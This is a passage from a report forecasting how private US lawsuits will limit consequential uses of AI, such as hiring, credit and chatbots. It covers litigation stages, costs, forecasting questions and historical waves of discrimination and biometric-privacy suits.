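# Forecasting how private lawsuits will shape the use of AI over the next ten years

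## How a lawsuit can limit the use of AI

Private litigation means civil lawsuits brought by individuals, groups or companies. In public enforcement, by contrast, a regulator or a state attorney general sues or imposes a penalty. Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, screen tenants, set credit terms, decide health-insurance claims, answer questions and drive cars. People who think these systems have harmed them have begun to sue, mostly in the United States. Few statutes deal specifically with AI. *AI Regulation Report*, a short survey of the main US cases by two University of Florida students (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), found that judges rely largely on doctrines that predate the technology.

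A forecast of whether private lawsuits will limit AI more than statutes and regulators do depends on who can sue whom, how long a case takes, what it costs the company, and how a dispute about one person changes the way the company treats everyone else.

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Keller is 56 and has handled insurance claims for twenty years. She applies for the same job at another insurer, which screens applicants with software licensed from a vendor, and she is rejected within the hour. Several former colleagues her age have had the same experience. The vendor is the system's developer, and the insurer is its deployer, the organisation that uses it on people.

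### What Keller can sue over, and whom

Some claims come from the common law, the rules judges have made in earlier cases. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, and product liability makes a seller liable for a defective product or a missing warning. Neither helps Keller much, because these rules grew out of injury cases and she lost a job opportunity. They matter more for chatbots and cars. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed. The parties have since agreed to settle, Chelle and Ahmad report. The common law can also favour the company. A Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors.

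Keller has a better claim under an older statute with a private right of action, which lets the injured person, and not only the government, sue. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 gives this right to workers aged 40 and over. The Fair Housing Act gives a similar right to tenants and buyers, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives one to people harmed by a background or credit report. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue over the collection of fingerprints and face scans without consent, and it sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. With fixed sums like these, plaintiffs don't have to prove a financial loss, and the total grows quickly across a large group.

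None of these statutes mentions AI, but Chelle and Ahmad conclude that employers remain fully liable for discriminatory results from automated tools. Their main example is a suit that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, brought against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The suit is good evidence of what the law forbids, but it doesn't show much about what private plaintiffs can achieve, because a public agency brought it.

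The remaining source is new AI statutes, only some of which let private people sue. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue. Colorado's broad 2024 AI act left enforcement to the state attorney general alone, so a person in Keller's position could complain to an official but could not sue under the act. State legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025, by Chelle and Ahmad's count, and most did not become law. For now, most private plaintiffs will rely on older rules.

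Keller sues both the insurer and the vendor of its hiring tool. The insurer is the obvious defendant, since it turned her down and the age-discrimination statute is aimed at employers. The vendor didn't hire or reject anyone, but it knows how the scoring works and may have hundreds of other customers. Her lawyers can argue that it acted as the employers' agent, a theory that a federal judge accepted at an early stage in Mobley v. Workday, a suit over hiring software. The choice of defendant matters for a forecast because a win against a deployer changes one company's hiring, whereas a win against a developer can change the tool for every company that licenses it.

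### From complaint to appeal

A worker with a discrimination claim must file a charge with the EEOC or a state agency before she can sue, as the Spiggle Law Firm's *Lifecycle of a Lawsuit* explains. For a federal age claim, she must then wait at least 60 days. Her complaint to the court sets out what happened, which law it broke and what she wants the court to do. The companies she sues generally have 21 days after receiving it to respond, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's guide.

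If Keller sues alone, a large company can afford the cost. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) estimates, from a survey of experienced trial lawyers, that the median employment case costs each side $88,000 through trial. The insurer Hiscox (2017) reported that small businesses spent an average of $160,000 to defend and settle an employee's claim. Both figures are old, so today's would be higher, but an insurer with billions in revenue would hardly redesign its hiring over a bill of that size.

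The pressure comes from suing on behalf of a group, which Keller can do unless she has agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. In a class action, one person sues for everyone in a similar position, and the result binds all who don't opt out. Federal age claims use a collective action instead, which covers only people who opt in. Her lawyers bring a nationwide collective action for the federal age claim and a class action under her state's discrimination law.

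The companies respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint does not describe a violation even if everything in it is true. They might argue that Keller has not identified what in the software disfavours older people, or that the vendor is not an employer. The average time judges take to rule ranges from 100 to 197 days across the three federal districts of North Carolina, according to a law firm's post on JD Supra. The insurer Chubb (2026) estimates that defending this stage costs $500,000 to $1 million in class actions over workplace benefit plans. Hiring cases are a different kind of suit, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the companies would spend.

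Many cases are over by this point. In *Class Action Litigation Report 2026*, Masarek and Hopkins (2026) used data from the legal-analytics company Lex Machina to study the federal class actions that closed between 2023 and 2025. Half had ended within 163 days of filing. They label 58% of the cases likely settlements, in which the class got no court-approved deal. In these cases, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the company paid the named plaintiff or the plaintiff gave up.

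If the judge lets Keller's case continue, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This is the first time anyone on her side sees how the software ranks people, what tests the vendor ran, and how pass rates differ by age. Discovery in a federal employment case typically takes three to five months, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law, but a nationwide dispute over software is likely to take far longer. It is also likely to be expensive. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) found that costs rise when both sides request electronic records, as they are bound to do in an AI case.

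The next step is certification, when the judge decides whether the case may proceed for the whole group. The companies will argue that each applicant failed for reasons of their own. Keller will reply that the same program scored them all, a stronger argument than plaintiffs have when hundreds of separate managers made the decisions. In the contested rulings that Masarek and Hopkins counted, judges refused certification 449 times, granted it in full 413 times and in part 95 times. The median certification came 759 days after filing, a figure to treat with caution because most certifications in the data were formalities on the way to a settlement that the parties had already reached.

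Collective actions follow a different procedure. Traditionally, a judge decides early, on fairly thin evidence, whether the workers are similar enough for lawyers to notify the others that they can join. After discovery, the company can ask the judge to break up the group. Some appeals courts have made the early step harder. Plaintiffs filed 2,474 proposed collective actions in federal court in 2025, down from 3,957 in 2016, and *Employment Law Cases Have Rebounded Except For FLSA* (2026) gives stricter certification as a possible reason. Most of those suits concern wages, so the decline may be weak evidence about age claims.

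Either side can also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. In Masarek and Hopkins's data, defendants won 392 class actions this way, compared with 59 for plaintiffs. Chubb puts the additional defence costs for this stage and class certification together at $3 million to $8 million.

A company that has lost on certification and summary judgment has strong reason to settle, because it now faces thousands of claims in one trial. A judge must approve the settlement of a whole class, and the median approval came 966 days after the suit was filed, or a little over two and a half years.

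Trials are rare. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases in the U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) ended during one in the year to September 2025. The total includes 148,428 cases closed by a single Florida district, but the share is below 1% even without them. The Global Legal Post's *US federal employment litigation jumps to seven-year high* (2026) gives a median wait for trial of 1,021 days in employment cases, and Masarek and Hopkins found a median of 1,434 days for class actions of all kinds. At trial, Keller must show that her account is more likely true than not. By Chubb's figures, the trial costs the defence another $2 million to $5 million, which brings its total to between $5.5 million and $14 million before any appeal.

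The loser can then appeal, which takes a median of about another year. When appeals courts ruled on the substance of a class-action decision, they overturned at least part of it 35% of the time.

A group suit that begins in December 2026 and moves at median speed comes to trial in late 2030 and finishes its appeal in late 2031. This estimate is rough because it adds medians from different sets of cases. By the same arithmetic, a suit that begins after the start of 2032 will probably not have a final ruling by the end of 2036. Most of the suits that limit AI through final judgments within the ten years must therefore start in the first half of that period, though settlements and fear of suits can limit its use sooner.

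### How one suit changes what companies do

Damages are the most familiar way a lawsuit can limit the use of AI. Keller could recover lost pay, or twice that if the violation was wilful. Across a group of plaintiffs, the total may exceed what the software saves. But a company can also keep using the software and treat occasional settlements as a running cost.

A judge can issue an injunction, which requires a company to do something or to stop doing it, and can also declare the parties' rights without awarding anything. Full wins are rare, so orders that follow them are too, and most changes in business practice come through settlement terms. In Carlton Fields' *Class Action Survey* (2026), 75% of the participating general counsel and other senior lawyers at large companies said their company had at some point agreed to a settlement that required such a change. Carlton Fields is a law firm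 that defends companies. Its question did not measure how many settlements contain such a term or how much the changes amounted to.

Internal documents uncovered in a lawsuit can also harm a company. If discovery turned up an email in which the vendor's engineers discussed lower scores for older applicants, regulators, journalists and other plaintiffs' lawyers would all want it. They might never get it, because material exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, as U.S. Courts notes, and settlement terms often stay private. A company can therefore pay partly for silence, and settling early tends to keep such documents from becoming public.

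A lawsuit can affect companies that were not part of it through their insurance. Many employers hold policies that cover discrimination claims. After several expensive cases, an insurer can raise the premium, ask how the applicant tests its software, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The effect depends on how much of a company's costs the insurer was covering. About 37% of the companies that Carlton Fields surveyed had some insurance for the cost of defending class actions, and for those companies it paid only 17% of the bill. Their median revenue was $13.7 billion. Smaller employers, which could not afford a multimillion-dollar defence, probably have more reason to care about their insurer's terms.

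Contracts between developer and deployer pass the risk along in a similar way. After Keller's suit, the insurer might require the vendor to test for differences by age and pay any resulting claims, and the vendor might forbid customers to reject anyone based on the score alone. Such clauses can spread through an industry even if no judge has ruled on the question.

Lastly, companies that have not been sued may limit their own use of AI after seeing others sued. In the Carlton Fields survey, 47% of respondents said they watch industry trends to head off new class actions, up from 37% a year earlier. One insurance lawyer described watching competitors and fixing dangerous practices long before a suit arrived. About 81% of respondents expected class actions over generative AI, while under 6% had faced one. If lawsuits do come to limit AI broadly, much of the effect will probably be on companies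 that are never sued. This effect is the hardest to measure because a company that quietly drops a tool seldom announces why.

### Terms for forecasting

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to learn from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For Keller's class action, the reference class might be contested certification rulings in federal class actions, where courts refused certification outright in 449 of 957 rulings, a base rate of 47%. A forecaster would start there and adjust up or down to account for a single program having scored every applicant. The same rate would be a poor starting point for her collective action, which faces a different test.

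A Brier score measures how accurate probability forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the judge would certify Keller's class and an 80% chance that the insurer would settle before trial, and both happened, the squared differences are 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is 0.265. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, because the confident forecast about settlement did not make up for the bad one about certification.

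## Stating the question so that the forecast can be scored

Suppose Ruth Keller wins, and the vendor has to change how its software ranks older applicants. Someone who predicted that lawsuits would limit AI more than statutes do can cite her case as evidence. So can someone who predicted the opposite, because she sued under a statute. The forecast can't be scored if the same event supports both predictions.

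Settlements often stay private, which makes the record even less clear. Governments also sue over the same products as private plaintiffs. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled with families while Florida was suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits against the company from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT next year, many people will credit "lawsuits" without distinguishing private suits from government ones. The word "limit" is also vague, since it could mean a warning label, a higher price or a withdrawn product.

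### Four outcomes and a rule for mixed cases

A better unit to count is the documented change. A company or public body in the United States withdraws an AI system, or alters how it works or what it is for, and the system affects people's jobs, homes, credit, health care, safety or legal position. Uses of this kind are consequential AI uses. Each change then goes to one of four outcomes:

- **Private suits:** the change follows from private litigation.
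- **Public enforcement:** the change follows from a government's suit or penalty.
- **Rules without a suit:** the company obeys a statute or a regulator's request before anyone sues or fines it.
- **None of these:** the tool works badly or costs too much, customers object, or a contract forbids it.

The main constraint is the outcome with the largest share of the changes.

In mixed cases, the coder first checks whether a judgment or settlement requires the change. If one does, the coder credits whoever brought the case, whether the claim rests on a statute or on the common law. Keller's win therefore counts as a private suit. Statutory claims count because a statute that only injured people enforce has no effect on a company until one of them sues.

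If no judgment or settlement requires the change, the coder looks for a dated source, such as a company statement or an email from discovery, that ties the change to a suit or a rule. A suit against a competitor counts if the source links the change to it. If the sources name several pressures together, the coder divides the credit equally among them. The coder assigns a change with no such source to "none of these".

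This default undercounts the effect of private suits, since it misses most of the tools that companies drop for fear of being sued. It also misses quiet compliance with a new statute. The alternative is to let coders guess at companies' motives, and two coders would often guess differently.

A copyright case against the AI company Anthropic shows how the rule works. Authors sued in August 2024 over the use of their books to train its models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* recounts that in June 2025 the judge ruled the training was fair use, meaning lawful without permission, but left the claim over 7 million pirated copies to a jury. Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery in history. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*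 (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Anthropic must also delete the pirated files, the head of the Authors Guild said in IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean*. The deletion is attributed to private suits because authors brought the case, even though copyright is a matter of statute and no jury ruled. But the case adds nothing to the total, because Anthropic was not using AI to decide anything about the authors or to provide them with a service.

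OpenAI's week in October is harder to code. The eight states filed separate complaints, but these share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing families, announced private suits the same week. Suppose OpenAI later restricts what ChatGPT will discuss with minors. If a settlement with the states requires this, a coder records one change, not eight, under public enforcement. If a settlement of one of the families' suits requires it, the coder records the change under private suits. If OpenAI acts on its own and cites both the states' complaints and the families' suits, the coder assigns half the change to each category.

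HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, excludes such cases because the product stayed on the market. The removal belongs in this report's count because the software affects who gets hired. If bad publicity were the only known cause, the removal would be classed as "none of these". Only a document linking it to a suit, a penalty or a rule would change that classification.

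### Three ways to measure the main constraint

Classifying changes by cause takes a lot of work, but researchers have done something close to it twice. Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced list of AI incidents that had 2,109 entries in October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and read the 143 entries that matched. In 91 of them, an organisation had given up an AI system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 37 or 38 of the 91 (the paper's text and a table differ by one), while ethical concerns contributed to 81.

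*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from an earlier Data Justice Lab project, found 61 automated systems that public agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Legal action was a factor in 19 of these cases, and doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31.

Neither count answers the forecasting question. Chappidi and Singh put lawsuits, data-protection rules and fear of liability in one category, so private suits must account for fewer than 38 cases, perhaps many fewer. Both teams let a case have several causes. Redden and colleagues' figures add up to 147 factors for 61 systems, an average of 2.4 each, and we can't calculate the share due to lawsuits without a rule for dividing credit among the causes. The reasons organisations give publicly can also mislead. Critics attacked Stanford's language model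 Alpaca for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Incident lists overrepresent events that make the news, so they are more likely to include a lawsuit than a company quietly following a new rule.

Comparing expected costs avoids arguments about motive. For each source of pressure, an analyst multiplies the chance of a payment by its likely size and adds the cost of defending suits or complying with rules. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicts that regulation will lead to $5 billion of spending on AI compliance by 2027. The Anthropic settlement alone equals 30% of that, so lawsuits look like a major constraint.

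But the settlement had little effect on Anthropic's product. Anthropic did not have to delete or alter its models, according to a lawyer quoted in States Newsroom's *Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement could set precedent*, and the law professor James Grimmelmann said in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) that the sum threatened neither the company's survival nor its competitive position. Measuring cost also misses the small landlord who pays nothing but stops using a screening tool after one letter from a lawyer. Most other cost figures, including settlement amounts and compliance budgets, are private.

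Surveys of company lawyers, like the Carlton Fields survey, can uncover decisions that never become public, but lawyers work on legal risk and will tend to see it behind their company's decisions. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, mostly outside legal departments, who described 17 systems that their organisation had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Legal concerns were a factor in one. This shows how much the answer depends on whom the researcher asks, but not that the law rarely matters, because the sample is tiny and many of the projects ended before they could have harmed anyone outside the organisation.

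Coding is the best of the three for a ten-year forecast because other people can repeat it in 2036 from public records. Costs and surveys are useful for checking whether coding has missed something large.

### Two published forecasts that went wrong

On the website Metaculus, people give probabilities for questions with deadlines. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) opened on 10 June 2023. Forecasters had to say whether, before 2026, a US court would "fine, or order a company to pay to claimants" at least $100 million "because of how they used data to train a large AI model". Their combined forecast was 10% when 60 people had answered. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus opened and closed a copy of the question, and 104 forecasters, including bots, put the chance at 15.5%.

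By that date Anthropic had agreed to pay fifteen times the threshold. A judge had given the deal preliminary approval, and the first $300 million had fallen due on 2 October, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The forecasters probably expected Anthropic to pay, but they had good reason to doubt that the payment fitted the question's wording. Anthropic owed the money under an agreement, and a judge who approves an agreement is not obviously ordering a company to pay. Final approval came on 20 July 2026, more than six months after the deadline. The reason for the payment was also arguable, since the judge had found the training itself lawful and the remaining claim was about piracy.

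A forecast of 15.5% on the Metaculus question gets a Brier score of 0.02 if the question resolves No and 0.71 if it resolves Yes. Which score it gets depends on how the person resolving the question reads the word "order", not on the forecaster's skill at predicting AI lawsuits.

Forecasts on two other sites show how much the wording matters. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) was about whether the two sides would announce a settlement of the piracy claims, and under its rules court approval didn't matter. It closed as Yes on 26 August 2025. The 11 forecasters had given a settlement a 25% chance, for a poor score of 0.56, but nobody could dispute the result. Manifold's *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages*, a play-money market on the same case, counted a settlement of any size as No. After the $1.5 billion deal, one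 trader said that some market should have resolved Yes on the news.

A question can avoid this by listing settlement as a separate answer. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025), about the image generator Midjourney, included "settled" as an option, and the first five forecasters gave it 33.2%, more than any ruling. The question should also specify the stage at which a settlement counts. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people appealed after the Anthropic settlement won final approval, so a settlement may be approved a year or more before it is beyond appeal.

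Gartner's forecast of "death by AI" legal claims is hard to score. In October 2025 the firm predicted that there would be more than 2,000 by the end of 2026. Gartner (2026) repeated the number in April, adding the word "worldwide", in a press release urging company lawyers to consider AI insurance. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025) gave the figure as 1,000 and described the claims as arising from safety failures, ranging from vehicle accidents to bad medical advice. Gartner did not define a claim in either release, so the term could mean a lawsuit, a claim on an insurance policy or a letter demanding compensation. It also did not name a register in which anyone could count them.

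The deadline is less than four weeks away, and nobody can say how close the total is. As a rough comparison for chatbots, if private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI five times in every week from Gartner's first announcement to the end of 2026, as they did in that one week of October, there would be about 310 suits. Most would probably not involve a death, since only one of the three that Tech Justice Law announced did. Gartner's number therefore looks several times too high on a narrow reading. It could be right, though nobody could check, on a broad reading that counts every demand for compensation after a fatal accident involving a car's software or a medical device anywhere in the world.

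### Four questions for 2031 and 2036

Each question below has a closing date and a source that anyone can check. The sources are the AIAAIC Repository; CourtListener, a free archive of US court records; and the AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker, which the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World maintains (*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). If a tracker closes, court records will replace it.

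1. **Main constraint, 2036.** Among changes to consequential AI uses in the United States between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will private suits have a larger share than each of the other three outcomes? Two people code the AIAAIC entries separately under the rule above, and a third settles disagreements. A tie counts as No, and the question is void if fewer than 50 changes qualify. The same count at the end of 2031 gives an interim result.

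2. **A large payment, 2031.** By 31 December 2031, will a private suit over a consequential AI use produce a judgment or settlement of at least $100 million in the United States? A class settlement counts once a judge gives final approval, and any other settlement counts once a party or a court filing confirms the amount. Later appeals make no difference. Copyright suits don't count, and suits under Illinois's biometric law count only if the defendant used the scan to make a decision about the person. CourtListener and the tort tracker are the sources.

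3. **Required changes, 2036.** By 31 December 2036, will judgments or court-approved settlements in private suits have required at least ten companies to withdraw or alter an AI system used in hiring, housing, credit or health coverage? Each company counts once. A payment alone doesn't count, and neither does a bare promise to obey the law. The source is the text of the orders and settlements on CourtListener.

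4. **Deaths, 2031.** By 31 December 2031, will private plaintiffs have filed at least 500 suits in US courts alleging that a chatbot contributed to someone's death? Each complaint counts once, even if a judge later combines it with others, and suits by attorneys general don't count. The source is the tort tracker, with CourtListener as a check. The threshold is a quarter of Gartner's number, for one kind of product in one country, with five more years to reach it.

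## How employment and privacy lawsuits spread

The forecasts for 2031 and 2036 depend partly on how fast suits multiply once the law allows them. The closest precedents for Ruth Keller's case are waves of suits under statutes with a private right of action. Suits over job discrimination and over fingerprint and face scans in Illinois have lasted long enough for judges or legislators to cut them back. Suits over the secret recording of conversations are still spreading and already involve AI products.

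### Job discrimination from 1964 to 1989

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It took effect in July 1965, and workers began to sue almost at once, but in small numbers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it could not sue employers, so workers had to do that themselves, apart from occasional cases brought by the Justice Department. In his legal history, David L. Rose describes 1965 to 1969 as the early years of enforcement and 1969 to 1975 as the years of growth.

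The law changed twice during that growth. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a utility that required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The ruling established disparate impact, under which unequal results can show discrimination without proof of intent. In 1972 Congress gave the EEOC power to sue private employers and extended the law against job discrimination to state and local governments and to schools, as the agency's *The 1970s* recounts.

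The Duke Power ruling depended partly on luck. In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, Siegelman and Donohue note that the Supreme Court might never have faced the question if Willie Griggs, the worker who sued, had settled, and that different facts might have produced a much less important doctrine. An early AI case could have the same influence, or none, depending on whether the company settles.

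In a 1991 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, John Donohue and Peter Siegelman counted 336 federal suits over job discrimination in 1970 and 7,613 in 1989. Federal court records list 92,090 such suits between July 1972 and March 1987, an average of more than 6,200 a year. Filings rose and fell with unemployment. Lost pay was the main thing a worker could win under Title VII, and people who lose a job in a recession usually lose more pay before they find another.

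The kind of complaint also changed. Most of the early suits challenged a refusal to hire, but by 1991 the great majority challenged a dismissal, according to a passage from the article quoted in Taylor's *The 1991 Civil Rights Act Has Hurt Its Intended Beneficiaries*. Dismissed workers know what happened to them, can often name colleagues who kept their jobs, and have a salary to point to, while rejected applicants have none of these advantages. This calls for caution in applying the precedent to AI, because the best-known suits over AI at work concern hiring.

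Supreme Court rulings in 1989 further reduced lawsuit filings, which were already falling slowly. One ruling made disparate impact harder to prove by requiring workers to identify the specific practice behind the unequal results. Selmi (2012) describes three decisions from that term as especially important in moving Congress to act.

### The second wave, after the 1991 Act

Congress overturned several of these decisions in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The act also let plaintiffs ask for a jury and recover up to $300,000 in damages for intentional discrimination, depending on the employer's size. Title VII had previously offered little beyond lost pay. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 let disabled workers sue employers for discrimination.

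Federal suits over job discrimination rose from 8,413 in 1990 to 23,796 in 1997 (Kyckelhahn and Cohen 2008, *Civil Rights Complaints in U.S. District Courts, 1990-2006*). In a later study of the 1990s, Donohue and Siegelman found that filings nearly doubled between 1992 and 1997, after falling by about 10% over the previous eight years. Suits had earlier tended to fall when unemployment fell, as it did during this rise, so the new statutes are the more likely cause. Farhang, in *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants*, also concludes that the 1991 Act led more private plaintiffs to sue by raising the value of a claim, though he acknowledges that the only earlier study of a very similar question suggested the opposite.

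The mix of cases fits this explanation. Sex and disability claims grew as a share of the total, while race and age claims shrank. The 1991 Act let workers win previously unavailable damages for sex or disability discrimination. It gave age plaintiffs no comparable damages, so it did little to raise the value of a claim like Keller's.

Private plaintiffs drove the increase. The EEOC's own suits fell from 450 in fiscal 1992 to 183 in fiscal 1996, while private filings climbed. However, Selmi finds that plaintiffs fared only marginally better after the act. The share of civil rights plaintiffs who won at trial stayed at about a third from 1990 to 2006, according to Kyckelhahn and Cohen. The median award in employment trials between 2000 and 2006 was $158,460.

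Employers responded largely by changing how they handled disputes. GAO's *Employment Discrimination* (1995), a survey by the investigative office of Congress, found that almost 90% of private employers with more than 100 workers used some alternative to court for discrimination complaints. Most relied on internal fact-finding, and almost 40% had a trained mediator on staff. Only about 10% used arbitration, but another 8.4% were considering a policy that would require it. GAO examined 26 arbitration policies, and 15 were less than five years old. The office linked employers' interest to multimillion-dollar jury awards, the new punitive damages and a 1991 Supreme Court ruling that upheld compulsory arbitration in the securities industry. The Cato Institute's *The Unintended Consequences of the '91 Civil Rights Act* describes subtler effects on whom employers hired and dismissed.

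Congress never repealed the 1991 Act, but the courts limited the lawsuits that followed by extending compulsory arbitration to most other workers in 2001 and by making nationwide classes harder to certify in Wal-Mart v. Dukes in 2011. Filings had already fallen to 14,353 by 2006, and in fiscal 2016 suits under the main discrimination statutes, not counting disability, reached their lowest total in 20 years, according to NT Lakis' *Employment Lawsuits Filed in Federal Court Declined Slightly Last Year*.

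Filings have since risen again. NT Lakis' *Employment Related Lawsuits Filed in Federal Court Increased Again in 2024* reports 13,526 for fiscal 2024, the most since 2012, plus 3,018 disability suits. The total is about 70% of the 1997 peak, although the two sets of statistics may classify cases slightly differently. *Employment Law Cases Have Rebounded Except For FLSA* reports that growth continued in 2025, when discrimination and disability claims helped push all federal employment cases to 26,635, the most since at least 2016. Even after two rounds of cutbacks, employers face many times more of these suits than they did in 1970.

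### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and it was unclear who would get the prints. The act requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a fingerprint or face scan. Hardly anyone sued under the act for the first seven years, although it allowed private lawsuits and set fixed damages from the start.

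In 2015, lawyers brought class actions against Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly over software that recognised faces in users' pictures. Legal Newsline (2026), an outlet critical of these suits, dates the wave from that year and counts thousands of class actions since. The number of suits rose steeply every year from 2017 to 2024, according to *DMCAR Trend #4* by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. By then plaintiffs' lawyers had turned to employers whose staff clocked in by fingerprint. There were many such employers, and the lawyers used one complaint as a template for the next.

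Lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act began to rise steeply two years before the ruling in Rosenbach v. Six Flags, which people often credit for the increase. In that case, a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a breach of the act without showing any further harm. The ruling sped up the growth in lawsuits by removing the companies' best defence.

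A judge approved a $650 million settlement of the Facebook case in 2021. The settlement required Facebook to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not agreed to it. That November, Facebook shut the system down worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, citing public concern and unsettled regulation. Under this report's coding rule, the lawsuit counts as the cause of the default setting but not of the worldwide shutdown.

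BNSF, a freight railway, was the first company to lose one of these cases before a jury. In 2022, jurors found that it had recklessly violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers who scanned their fingerprints at its yards. The judgment came to $228 million, or $5,000 per driver. The judge later threw out the amount because damages under the act are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

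The case against Clearview AI did the most to restrict a consequential use of AI. The company had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search tool for police. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. It also agreed not to provide access to police or other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years. A separate class action settlement gives class members a 23% stake in the company because Clearview could not afford a large payment.

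Other companies kept features or products out of Illinois. Google did not offer users there a 2018 feature that matched selfies to museum portraits, and Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in the state. Meta switched off some camera filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022 and said it wanted to avoid meritless suits under the two states' laws. These examples are good evidence that the threat of suits can change a product, but none of them involves a product used to make decisions about a person's job, home or health. For employers, which do make such decisions, the cheapest response was usually to add a consent form and keep the scanner.

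Texas has a law similar to Illinois's, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The first suit under it, filed against Meta in 2022, settled two years later for $1.4 billion, more than twice what the company paid in the Illinois class action. But a small Texas employer with a fingerprint clock faced little risk of being sued. Private suits in Illinois reached restaurants, warehouses and nursing homes that no attorney general would have had time to pursue.

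### How Illinois cut its wave back

In February 2023, in Cothron v. White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law each time it scans a person without consent, not only the first time. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingers to reach their pay stubs and computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 of them. The judges acknowledged the concern and suggested that legislators deal with it.

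The Illinois legislature amended the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation. The governor signed the amendment on 2 August 2024. For White Castle's 9,500 workers, the new limit would mean at most $47.5 million in damages. In April 2026, in Clay v. Union Pacific, a federal appeals court applied the limit to suits already pending when the amendment passed, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains.

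New filings fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to Duane Morris figures quoted in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. Legal Newsline reports that this was the lowest level in at least eight years and that settlements also fell sharply. The amendment is the obvious cause but perhaps not the only one, since lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also pointed to other factors. After so many years of suits, most large employers in Illinois had presumably started to collect signed releases.

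The suits have continued. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) describes judges who still certified classes over companies' objections, and lawyers who brought thousands of nearly identical claims to arbitration at once, which can cost a company as much as a class action. Because damages now depend on the number of people scanned rather than the number of scans, lawyers have more reason to sue places that draw large crowds. Legal Newsline describes recent suits against the Chicago Cubs baseball team as a sign of this shift.

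### Old wiretap laws and new AI products

Many plaintiffs' lawyers turned from Illinois to California. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 forbids listening in on or recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, and it lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Legislators had telephone taps in mind, but around 2020 lawyers began to apply the law to software that records what visitors do on a website, and soon to chat windows. They argued that a shop's software supplier eavesdrops on the shop's conversations with its customers. Suits multiplied after a federal appeals court held in May 2022, in Javier v. Assurance IQ, that a website must get consent before it starts recording.

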